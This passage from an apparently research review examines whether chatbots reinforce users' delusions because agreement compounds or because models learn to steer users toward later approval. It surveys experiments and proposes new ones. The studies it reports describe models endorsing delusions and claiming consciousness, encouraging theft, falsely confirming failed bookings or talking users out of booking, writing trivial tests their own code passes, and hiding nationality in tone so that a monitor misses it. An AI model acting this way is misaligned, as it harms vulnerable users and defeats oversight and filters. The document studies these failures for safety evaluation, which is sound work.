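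In the chat interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.85 per reply, but these averages don't show a difference in timing. GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning, with a peak at the fourth reply and a decline afterward. GPT-5 started low and peaked near the end, when a user in a spiral would need help more.

Reinforcement of delusions followed another pattern, with the two models behaving much alike for the first few replies and then diverging sharply in the second half of the conversation. This fits compounding, because a model with a stronger tendency to continue its own text would look ordinary until it had written some text to continue. A steering policy could produce the same curve if users reject extreme claims early on and reward them later. The similar early replies are evidence that GPT-4o was not more willing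 to reinforce delusions from the start.

Even that conclusion holds only for the chat interface. Through the API, GPT-4o reinforced delusions much more strongly from the first reply, and the chat version caught up only after about the fifteenth reply. The API version of GPT-5 also changed over time. In tests in August 2025, it showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by October the ratio had reversed. To explain what happened to a particular user, an evaluator therefore needs to test the same version through the same interface at around the date of the user's conversation.

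The turn-by-turn curves are based on just 14 conversations per version, and the graders agreed only moderately on individual replies. The design also cannot show if replies influence a user's decision to stay, because the simulated user had instructions never to end the conversation.

### Changing what the chatbot knows about the user

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, based their simulated users on real people's Reddit posts. They chose people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal, and a comparison group from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. For each person, a small OpenAI model read five old posts and imitated their author in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two small open models. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 by how closely its language resembled posts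 from the first set of forums.

The first group's scores rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three chatbots, while the comparison group's fell by slightly more than 0.01. The paper calls the first group "Treatment", which is misleading because both groups talked to the same chatbots, and the treatment is the person's posting history. The conversations went differently depending on who was talking, but there was no version in which the simulated user talked to someone else or wrote alone. The increase could therefore come partly from the model playing the user, which was rereading and continuing its own increasingly strange messages.

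In a second experiment, the researchers did change the chatbot. Before each reply, they added the score of the user's latest message to the chatbot's instructions and told it to respond accordingly. The scores now fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. The simulated users were built the same way as before, so this is good evidence that the chatbots' replies affected where these conversations went. In one example, a user thought a website's moderators were targeting him. The original chatbot asked what other patterns he had noticed, while the one with the score said it could not confirm what the moderators intended and offered to explain how moderation works.

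The fall doesn't necessarily mean the simulated users became less deluded. The researchers trained the classifier to recognise which forums posts came from, so it responds partly to subject matter. A calm discussion of feeling unreal can score high, and changing the subject to how websites work can lower the score even if the user's beliefs stay the same.

The experiment offers a little evidence against planned steering. A model that aimed to deepen users' delusions could have used the score to find the moments when they were most receptive, but these models became more cautious. However, the instructions called it a "delusion score", and safety training has taught models to be careful around such words. A model that had learned to steer users in ordinary conversations might therefore have become just as cautious when given that label.

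## Changing the history while keeping the model fixed

In chat logs, the user, the assistant and the topic all change together, so it is hard to tell what caused a particular reply. An experimenter can instead keep the model fixed and change only the conversation history it receives. The usual method, called injected history, is to place a ready-made conversation before a test message and send both to the model. The model processes the assistant's lines as its own past replies. Nicholls and colleagues point out that the programming interface presents injected and genuine histories identically, so the model has no formal way to tell them apart.

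The procedure has three steps:

1. Vary the amount of history. The model gets none, some or all of an escalating conversation, followed by the same test message. The compounding account predicts more agreeable replies as the conversation gets longer. A steering move can appear with no history at all, and extra history should matter mainly when it reveals more about the user.
2. Vary the content at equal length. The experimenter compares the escalating conversation with an equally long one about something else. If agreement compounds in the model, only a history that contains agreement should make the next reply more agreeable. If the model steers, information about the user should matter even when the assistant has not yet agreed with anything.
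3. Remove or correct the assistant's earlier agreement, and leave the user's messages alone. The next reply should then become less agreeable if agreement compounds, while a steering move should persist.

A longer history usually contains both more agreement and more information about the user, so varying only the length cannot separate the two explanations. The third step comes closest to separating them, but researchers have studied it least.

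### Adding more of the same conversation

In September 2025, a researcher on Nicholls and colleagues' team played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation (about 30,000 tokens) with GPT-5.0 Instant on the ordinary ChatGPT site. Halfway through, Lee and the chatbot were discussing glitches in what might be a simulated world. By the end, the chatbot had named itself Anima and said it was becoming conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence. Lee by then believed he could edit reality.

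In each test, the researchers gave one of five other models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by one of 12 test messages, such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, including accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, including offering another explanation.

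GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 with no history to 2.08 with the full history. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its increase fell just short of statistical significance. The other two models became safer. Claude Opus 4.5's average safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, and GPT-5.2 Instant's rose from 1.71 to 2.71.

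The replies illustrate these scores. When asked about its consciousness with no history, GPT-4o said it was not conscious. With all 116 turns in view, it called itself "an emergent mind". GPT-5.2 changed in the opposite direction. With no history, it took Lee's claim to be the simulation's administrator as a metaphor and offered to help him write a creative manifesto. After 50 turns, it refused to help him design experiments on reality and warned that his interpretations were becoming fixed. GPT-4o treated the longer history as a story to continue, while GPT-5.2 found more evidence in it that Lee was ill.

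This experiment used a single invented conversation, and each model wrote only one reply to each combination of history and message. When the researchers generated five more replies for two of the combinations, the model's stance mostly stayed the same. The averages for 116 turns also seem to include three extra messages that made sense only after the whole story, although the significance tests used only the 12 shared messages.

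A more serious limitation is that the content changed along with the length. Lee's grandiosity and the chatbot's claims to be conscious appear mostly in the second half, so a model that read 116 turns read a more extreme conversation as well as a longer one. Nicholls and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that an equally long but unremarkable conversation would have done the same harm.

### Replaying real conversations

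Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real histories instead in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 people in the same collection of chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed. For each user message in a stretch, the tested model read the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. A language model acting as judge scored the reply, and the program then discarded it, so the tested model's own replies never became part of the history.

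To study the effect of conversation length, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 more messages from earlier in the same conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with no added messages and 41.1% with 350. The table gives the estimated change in each broader category per 100 added messages.

| GPT-5.4's behaviour | Change per 100 added messages |
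|---|---|
| Expressing romantic or friendly attachment, or a unique bond | about +6 percentage points |
| Delusional content, including claims of sentience | about +4 points |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | about −4 points |
| Sycophancy | no clear change |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | no clear change |

These estimates come from the equation

y = α + β_d (N / 100) + β_p (p / 0.1) + error

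where y is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the assistant's earlier replies that show the same behaviour. The table reports β_d, the effect of length when p stays the same. Moore and colleagues conclude that length has an effect beyond the behaviour the assistant has already shown.

This doesn't rule out compounding, because the equation controls for the share of the assistant's earlier replies that endorse a delusion, not the number. If the share is half, a history with 20 replies contains 10 endorsements and one with 200 contains 100. Research on "many-shot" attacks, which Nicholls and colleagues cite, found that a model is more likely to copy a behaviour when its input contains more examples of it. The 100 endorsements could therefore have more influence than the 10, even though p is 0.5 in both cases.

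The result for sycophancy is also ambiguous. Longer histories may have had no effect on it, or the assistant's earlier sycophancy may account for any effect they had. The 30.0% and 41.1% figures come from partly different sets of conversations, because the 41.1% figure could include only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages.

In Nicholls and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 got worse with more history, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2, got better. This may be because they had different starting points. GPT-5.2 improved between no history and 50 turns, whereas GPT-5.4 could already read up to 20 messages before the researchers added any. The first few dozen messages may alert a careful model to the danger, and the next few hundred may make it less cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 may show the same pattern, since its safety score fell from 2.79 after 50 turns to 2.47 after 116. With the full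 history, it tried to talk Lee out of recruiting followers but assured him that "the ledger is real".

Replays can also make models look better than they are. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its replayed replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which GPT-4o had also written. Moore and colleagues expected this gap because they had picked stretches where the original chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at the same reply tends to be closer to average. The replay also lacked the system instructions and memory that the original chatbot may have had. So a developer who replays old transcripts through a new model can't credit the whole improvement to the new model.

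### Continuing an escalation that another model started

None of the five models in Nicholls and colleagues' experiment had written Anima's lines, so GPT-4o could not have planned the first 116 turns. Its next reply still took the delusion further. It could do this without any aim, because the most likely next message from a character who believes in the simulation is one written as if the simulation were real.

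A few words can have the same effect as a long history. When a user with no earlier conversation told Grok they loved it and asked if it felt the same, Grok replied that it had no emotions. When the researchers added the name Anima and a mention of shared discoveries, Grok declared its love in return. The new wording suggested a different kind of scene, even though no agreement had built up. Moore and colleagues saw something similar in a Qwen model's written reasoning, which often justified the model's replies by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay.

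Escalation in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the model was steering towards it. Injecting a history rules out only the possibility that this model's own earlier replies led to the escalation. It doesn't rule out steering, because a steering policy given an already convinced user can still choose the reply that earns the most later reward from such users, no matter who convinced them.

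The effect of the history still depends on the policy. The two safer models received exactly the same history as GPT-4o, but Claude typically broke off the story, told Lee that it was not Anima and apologised for having encouraged him. GPT-5.2 also apologised for earlier replies. Both models treated those replies as their own mistakes, although GPT-5.0 had written them. If a policy pushes back harder as agreement accumulates, the model's replies slow the escalation.

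The real histories gave a similar range of results. In the stretches of conversation that Moore and colleagues chose to test whether models endorse delusions, GPT-5.4 Mini endorsed them in 0.2% of its replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.3%, GPT-4o in 36.7% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%.

Even GPT-4o did not go along with the history on every point. When Lee wanted to stop his medication, all five models advised him to consult whoever had prescribed it. Nicholls and colleagues suspect that developers had trained their models on this situation after bad publicity. With the full history, GPT-4o still gave that advice but accepted Lee's belief that the drugs were dulling his perception of the simulation, so the training had apparently changed its advice about medication without changing how it treated the belief behind his decision.

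The test is partly artificial for Claude and GPT-5.2, because they might never have let a conversation reach the point that Lee's did. Their replies therefore show how they recover from another model's mistakes rather than how they behave in a conversation of their own. This recovery matters in practice, because a user can continue an old conversation after the company has replaced the model.

### Changing the content at equal length

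The length of a conversation history might by itself make a model more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested this with the conversations of 38 students at US colleges. Each student used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, mostly for everyday things like writing, coursework and practical advice. They sent 90 queries on average, and their histories averaged about 34,000 tokens.

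The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong. They presented each account in one of four ways: alone, after a student's conversations, after a short "memory profile" summarising those conversations, or after unrelated conversations of the same length about facts and writing tasks. The table shows the results for three of the models, with changes in percentage points.

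| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |

For these models, unrelated text produced much or all of the increase that a student's real conversations did. The researchers had expected no mirroring from text that contained nothing about the student. The Llama figures are less reliable because the researchers excluded cases where the model wrote gibberish, which happened after 55% of the unrelated histories and 38% of the students' own. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the students' conversations or their profiles.

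A larger Meta study from October 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found that long unrelated text had the opposite effect. The researchers sent 14 models 3,298 messages written to draw agreement, each in the voice of a particular fictional user. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification and the reply didn't provide it. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples.

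| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 percentage points |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then long text on maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long text on maths, science and coding alone | −1.45 |

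The long texts were all about 32,000 tokens. Length alone doesn't make models in general more agreeable, since the technical text slightly reduced agreement while equally long personal conversations increased it. The results may differ because the studies used different models and tasks, or because the unrelated text differed. A series of technical questions and answers may make a model more likely to check claims, while a series of obliging replies to writing requests may make it more likely to go along with the user. Neither result will necessarily hold for another model, so evaluators should run the equal-length comparison on the model they are testing.

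The profile result is the most relevant to choosing between the two accounts, because a profile contains no earlier replies and so gives the model no agreement to continue. The profile still raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference. The models were therefore adapting to the particular user, as the steering account predicts.

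Ordinary sycophancy predicts it too, because a model with information about the user can better predict what will please them immediately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, with no profile or history, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time with the most open users. A policy that maximizes only the next rating would behave this way.

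In the student study, having a conversation history brought two models' political explanations closer to the student's politics only when the model could infer what those politics were. The difference between no understanding of the student's politics and a very accurate one was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

However, information about the user can't explain every result. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a long personal conversation increased agreement even when it came from a different fictional user. That conversation would have given a steering policy information about the wrong person. A more likely explanation is that personal conversation makes the model friendlier, which is again an effect of the preceding text. Neither study varied how much the assistant had agreed with the user in the conversation history, so neither measures compounding directly.

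### What people reward in a single reply

If the policy determines how a model responds to a history, the source of the policy's tendency to agree matters. In three public datasets where people had chosen between replies, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie.

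Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and about 52% in Community Alignment, compared with 60% in the earlier example of raters who chose flattery. If nothing else about the replies differed, a standard reward model would score the more agreeable one about 0.36 higher in the first two datasets and 0.1 higher in the third.

Much of this preference was for warranted agreement. When a user made a valid factual claim, for instance, people often preferred the more agreeable reply. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the more agreeable reply had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Training on Chatbot Arena votes may therefore teach a model to side with users who are in the wrong, while training on Community Alignment may not.

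These results weaken the simple idea that people like flattery and models learn it from them. But they don't count against the compounding account as a whole, because training can amplify a small preference, and a model can learn to agree in general from many cases where agreement was warranted. The researchers did not train a model on these datasets to test whether either happens. The comparisons also concern single replies, so they provide no evidence about whether developers reward agreement for its effects on later turns.

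### Removing the assistant's own replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, February 2026) tested what happens when a model can no longer read its earlier replies. The researchers took real conversations about subjects such as coding, science and creative writing, and kept the user's messages. They replaced every assistant reply with the placeholder "[Response provided]" in one version and with a one-sentence summary in another. They tested four models, from a small Qwen model to GPT-5.2.

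Replies based on the summaries were often as good as those based on the full history, or better, and the placeholders reduced quality only modestly. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. Another is that the old replies sometimes made new ones worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of mapping data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first method, which caused a bug. It didn't make this mistake when the researchers removed the earlier reply.

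A language model acting as judge found problems of this kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. The researchers took the 96 of the three most common types and replaced all the earlier assistant replies with filler of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or unrelated code, while leaving the user's messages unchanged. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge found none of the 96 problems.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to the third step, and it suggests that the content of the assistant's earlier replies matters more than their length. But the drop from 96 to zero exaggerates the effect of that content. Two of the three types consist of repeating a false fact or faulty code from an earlier reply, which the model can hardly do once that reply is removed. The researchers also retested only replies that had already gone wrong, and some of those might have come out right on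 a second attempt even with the original history.

Huang and colleagues measured errors and reply quality, not sycophancy. A false fact that a model carries from one reply to the next resembles a repeated endorsement, but the two could behave differently. Users often want correct facts and may complain about errors, whereas a user with a grand theory may welcome every repeated endorsement.

The filler could also confound a study of sycophancy. In one case, GPT-5.2 called its earlier replies "unrelated garbage text" and apologised. A model may become more careful simply because its earlier replies look like malfunctions. If it then agreed less with the user, the experimenter could not tell whether the cause was the strange filler or the lack of agreement in the earlier replies.

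### Correcting agreement instead of removing it

In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, the models wrote their own replies, so agreement could build up naturally. Each distressed user had two versions, one with a delusion and one without, and both opened with the same turns. The models recognised distress about equally often in both, but they referred the user for help up to 4.5 times less often when the delusion was present.

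The link between this failure and a model's acceptance of the user's premises is consistent with compounding. But the experimenters controlled whether the user was deluded, not how much the model accepted. A model that tends to accept false premises may also tend to neglect safety advice, even if neither tendency causes the other. To show that accumulated acceptance caused the failure, the experimenters would have had to vary that acceptance while keeping the user's messages the same.

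Instructing a model to assess the user's distress before each reply made it safer with users who were only distressed, but the benefit disappeared when they were also deluded. Instructing it to assess whether the user was deluded, and then write itself a recommendation for how to respond, significantly reduced its endorsement of delusions. Even then, it referred deluded users to help less often than users who were only distressed, and the most vulnerable models were unreliable at recognising delusions. Adding text can therefore partly counteract the influence of the earlier conversation, provided that the text identifies the actual problem.

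The effect of a correction within a conversation may not last. In a small study posted on a forum in November 2026, Luthra found that models criticised claims they saw in isolation, but drifted back after corrections in a conversation. Compounding would explain the drift, because a correction leaves the earlier agreement in the history, but so would a steering policy that resumes after an interruption, or a user who keeps pressing the same point. The study is too small to distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that a single corrected reply is a poor test of recovery, and that evaluators should follow the conversation for at least several more turns.

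### Rewriting only the agreement

None of these studies kept the user's messages and rewrote only the assistant's agreement. Such a study could use Moore and colleagues' conversation histories, Huang and colleagues' method for editing histories, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' measure, which separates warranted from unwarranted agreement.

The experiment would start with long conversations in which the assistant repeatedly endorsed a false or unsupported belief. For each one, the experimenter would prepare four versions that end with the same user message:

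- the user's last message alone
- all the user's messages, with the assistant's agreeing replies rewritten as neutral ones
- all the user's messages, with the agreeing replies reworded but still agreeing
- the original conversation

A neutral reply would be as long as the original and contain the same information, but would not endorse the belief or praise the user. If the user asks whether his pattern in pi could break codes, the reply might explain how codes work and what a test would involve. It should not argue against him, because that would add a correction as well as remove the agreement. The version with reworded agreement tests whether editing alone changes the model's behaviour. The tested model should write many replies to each version, and the people or programs that score them should not know which version each reply followed.

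Suppose a model endorses the belief in 20% of its replies when it sees only the last message, in 35% when it sees all the user's messages with neutral replies between them, and in 70% when it sees the original conversation. If the reworded version also gives 70%, the assistant's earlier agreement accounts for 35 points, the user's earlier messages add 15, and the remaining 20 occur without any history. A result like this would be strong evidence that agreement compounds in the model. If the neutral version gave 68% instead, the model's earlier agreement would have almost no direct effect on its next reply, and any compounding would have to happen through the user's responses to that agreement.

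Models like Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant could show the opposite difference. Both became more protective as Lee's conversation went on, but it is unclear whether they were reacting to his increasingly worrying messages or to the assistant's obvious mistakes. If they were reacting to the mistakes, replacing those replies with neutral ones would make the models less careful.

The experimenter could also rewrite only some of the agreeing replies. If the self-influence that Mehta and colleagues estimated from chat logs is real, the last five replies account for about 75% of the total influence of a long run of endorsements. Neutralising those five should then remove most of the influence, while neutralising five from the beginning of a long conversation should remove almost none. If the early replies mattered just as much, the estimates from the logs would probably reflect something else,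 such as the topic of the conversation.

The main practical difficulty is that the user's messages respond to what the assistant originally wrote. "You're right, this changes everything" makes little sense after a neutral reply, and it also implies that the assistant agreed earlier. The experimenter could leave out conversations with many such messages or write the user's side in advance so that it fits either version. Real conversations are more realistic, but leaving some out loses some of the most intense ones, which scripted messages can include, so it would be worth doing both.

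The experiment would also need nearly 400 independent replies to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40%. Moore and colleagues' 589 histories may not be enough, because they come from only 18 people and replies to the same person's conversations are not independent. Comparing versions of the same conversation would recover some of the lost precision, but adding participants would help more.

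A high rate of agreement with the neutral replies in place would not establish steering. By the end of such a conversation, the user's own messages express strong conviction, and a model that only says what will please the user now would agree with them too. To distinguish that model from one that steers, an experimenter has to change the reward rather than the history.

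## Testing whether a model gives up approval now for approval later

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, mostly in conversations of one or two turns. In some of these conversations, the chatbots learned to influence what users did in ways that could raise the ratings of later replies. It is less clear whether any of the chatbots gave up immediate approval to do this.

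They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Each round of further training had four steps:

1. The model held 160 conversations in each scenario, all with different openings.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rated every reply from 1 to 10.
3. The program combined the ratings into one score per conversation, ranked the conversations, and kept the top and bottom sixteenth. Out of 160 conversations, that is ten of each.
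4. It labelled every reply in the top conversations as good and every reply in the bottom ones as bad, then made the good replies more probable and the bad ones less.

The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only labels like these, so a company could run it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

Labelling whole conversations gives early replies credit for later approval, so training can reinforce an opening reply that annoys the user if higher ratings later outweigh the low one. The method is also noisy because each opening produced only one conversation, so the ranking partly reflects which users were easy to please.

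One appendix to the paper describes a conversation's score as the sum of its ratings, and another as their average. The difference matters only where simulated users could leave early, because a sum then rewards the chatbot for keeping them in the conversation.

### Results from single exchanges

Two of the four training environments had only one reply per conversation, so nothing that happened later could affect the score. In "therapy-talk", users described a temptation such as gambling or theft and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan clever and the theft "a temporary loan". In "political-questions", the model learned to agree with users' politics, however extreme.

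These results show that training on immediate approval can push a model to endorse theft in its first reply. They fit the compounding account, because a longer plan isn't needed to explain that behavior.

The model also learned from single exchanges to target the 2% of therapy-talk users who rewarded harmful advice. Williams and colleagues ran follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of user and changed the clues that distinguished them. When the only clue was that one group liked red and the other liked blue, the model learned which colour went with which ratings. It learned faster from this clue than from user profiles that described the vulnerable group as gullible, perhaps because that description made the safety-trained model more careful.

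When the clues in the opening message were faint, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but did so easily in two. When the openings were identical, it had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who would reward this and 20% of those with users who wouldn't.

A model needs more than one turn to tell apart users who send the same opening message, but it doesn't have to give up any approval to do so. It can write the safest opening reply, read the user's reaction, and then write whatever will please that user most. A policy that maximizes only the current rating can also learn to adapt to users in this way.

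### Results from two turns

The "action-advice" environment comes closest to the steering account. Its users are unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. In one opening, a stressed worker asks whether online bingo would be a safe way to relax. After the chatbot's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program draws his decision at random using that estimate. If he goes ahead, he enjoys it, and his good mood can raise his ratings of later replies. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

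Here training credited the first reply with a later rating, which rose because of what the user had done. But the results don't show that the first reply itself was rated lower than another reply would have been. A user hoping for permission to play bingo may immediately rate an encouraging reply highly. If so, training on single replies would teach the same behaviour. To find out, Williams and colleagues would have had to train a second model in the same environment and credit each reply only with its own rating.

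They also concede that the setup is unrealistic, because harmful acts don't reliably turn out well. They respond that a model could learn to identify the users who will enjoy the act at first and encourage only them. The targeting results make this plausible, although the targeted users revealed their preferences through immediate ratings.

In "booking-assistance", the chatbot tries to book something for the user and the booking tool fails. In one case, the user wants tickets to the musical *Hamilton*, and the chatbot's instructions state that he won't know about the failure unless the chatbot mentions it. Because the simulated users disliked errors, the chatbot learned to hide them, either by claiming that the booking had succeeded or by carrying on as if nothing had happened. It also learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit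 New York in such weather.

Talking someone out of a trip looks like steering, because a user who no longer wants a ticket won't complain later that he didn't get one. It also lets the chatbot avoid an immediate bad rating for admitting the error. Avoiding that rating would be enough to explain the behaviour, and Williams and colleagues attribute the false confirmations to short-term feedback.

### What filters and standard tests missed

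Williams and colleagues tried to prevent these behaviours by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking environment, this filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned to divert users from booking instead. The filter missed much of this, even though it was given the failed tool calls and told to treat hiding an error as deception.

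In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data didn't help much either, even when they made up 75% of it.

Anyone who looks only for lies or open flattery could therefore conclude that training had fixed a model when it had only changed the model's tactics. The diversion is also harder for users to discover than a false confirmation. They will notice if a ticket they expect doesn't arrive, but if they have decided against the trip, they may never learn that the booking failed.

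Standard tests often missed the trained behaviour too. One measures how much a hint such as "I think the answer is…" changes the model's accuracy on quiz questions. Another measures whether the model praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to have written it. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original on these tests. When only 2% of therapy-talk users had rewarded harmful advice, the difference from the original disappeared. Adding safety examples to the training improved some models' scores but left their behaviour in therapy-talk largely unchanged.

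This happened because the tests contained few of the situations in which training had rewarded harm. The behaviour did extend beyond its training environment. For instance, the model trained on action-advice also lied consistently about bookings. A low score on a general sycophancy test is therefore weak evidence against steering, and an evaluator needs to test the model on the kinds of users and conversations that appeared in its training.

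### Training over ten turns

If models learn steering from later reward, training on longer conversations should produce more of it. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten turns in exploratory experiments. Training was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with training on one or two turns. They concluded that their method was too weak an optimiser for conversations of that length.

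This explanation is plausible. Take the earlier example of a steering move that lowers approval by 0.2 now and raises each later rating by 0.05. In a ten-reply conversation, the nine later ratings gain 0.45 altogether, so the total rises by 0.25. Suppose that each rating also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total of ten ratings then has a standard deviation of about 1.6, more than six times the gain. For a flattering reply that raises a single rating by 0.2, the standard deviation is only 2.5 times the gain. Training would need about six times as many conversations to detect the steering move as reliably as the flattery, and each would be ten times as long.

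But an experiment might find no steering only because the optimiser was too weak to teach it. An experimenter can check by including a harmless task with the same delay, such as one where asking a clarifying question slightly annoys the user but leads to better answers several turns later. If the model learns to ask the question but not to steer, a weak optimiser is probably not the reason.

Researchers have since trained models successfully on conversations of several turns. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied tasks such as persuading a buyer to view a house. They used a separate language model to track the listener's beliefs after each message, and measured how far those beliefs were from the truth. They then trained a model over whole dialogues with a reward that penalized deception, and it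 deceived 77.6% less than other instruction-tuned models. Crediting early replies with later results can therefore make a model more honest if the reward depends on whether the listener ends up with true beliefs.

In 2026, Suh and colleagues trained assistants on conversations with up to five user messages until the assistants' scores stopped improving. Naous and colleagues trained on simulated users' own ratings, a reward closer to the kind that could teach steering. If a five-turn test found no steering, a weak optimiser would therefore be a less convincing explanation than it was in 2024. However, neither study measured whether the assistant gave up approval on its first reply in exchange for higher ratings later.

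Five turns is also short compared with the conversations that cause concern. Allan Brooks's lasted three weeks, although 91% of the conversations in the public collection that Suh and colleagues used had five turns or fewer.

### Cutting the credit between steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made the comparison missing from the action-advice experiment, though not in conversations with users. In *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", they trained pairs of models on the same tasks with the same scores for each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited each step with its own score and all later ones, while MONA credited it only with its own. Under MONA, that score can include an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later, but it can't depend on what actually happens later.

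In a programming task, the model first wrote tests and then code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, even if they were easy. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that its own code could easily pass. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on thorough tests that neither model had seen.

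A loan task is more like steering because the model influenced a later decision through its wording. It first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the new summary described the same income and expenses less favourably. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality caught almost none of this. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

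Farquhar and colleagues then gave the summaries to a fixed copy of the original model, which had learned no private code. Early in training, the slanted summaries influenced this copy nearly as much as they influenced the trained model. The trained model became much better at reading its own hints only later. The model had therefore learned, from credit assigned at a later step, to write text that swayed a reader outside the training. That reader was another language model with no stake in the decision, so the result doesn't show that the same method would work on a person.

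Neither task required the model to give up reward, because the easy tests were correct and the slanted summaries passed the monitor. The third task did, although it tested an agent on a simple grid instead of a language model. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. It could earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing two boxes into the hole. Each move reduced its reward by 0.01, so blocking the camera meant a small loss before a larger gain.

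Agents learned to block the camera only when they looked beyond the next step, and they had to look further ahead when blocking it took more boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reanalysed the released results and found that 91.5% of ordinary runs exploited the camera, while none of the MONA runs did.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its reward immediately. This makes the method useful for telling the two explanations apart. Cutting credit between turns should remove the incentive for steering but not for flattery.

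However, the score for each step must not depend on anything that happens later. In one version of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by what the fixed model decided after reading it. The model being trained went back to conveying nationality through tone, even though training still counted only one step. In a conversation, the same problem would arise if a judge scored the first reply after seeing how the user responded to it.

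### Training two copies with different credit

An experimenter could make the same comparison in conversations by training two copies of one model. Both would hold whole conversations with the same simulated users, who would rate every reply. If r_t is the rating of reply t and the conversation has T replies, the copies differ only in how much credit that reply receives:

own-rating copy: r_t

later-rating copy: r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

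The comparisons by Suh and colleagues and Baldo and colleagues changed more than this, because only the multi-turn models trained on histories containing their own earlier replies. In the proposed experiment, both copies would continue their own conversations.

After training, each copy would write a first reply to the same new opening messages. One fixed model would then write all later replies for both, so any difference in later ratings would come from the first reply. The experimenter would measure how much approval the later-rating copy lost on its first reply and how much it gained afterward.

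If the steering account is right, the later-rating copy should lose some approval at first and gain more than that later. In the example about the digits of pi, it would lose 0.2 on the first reply and gain 0.4 on the next. If the compounding account is right, the two copies should behave much alike, even if both flatter their users and both sets of conversations escalate.

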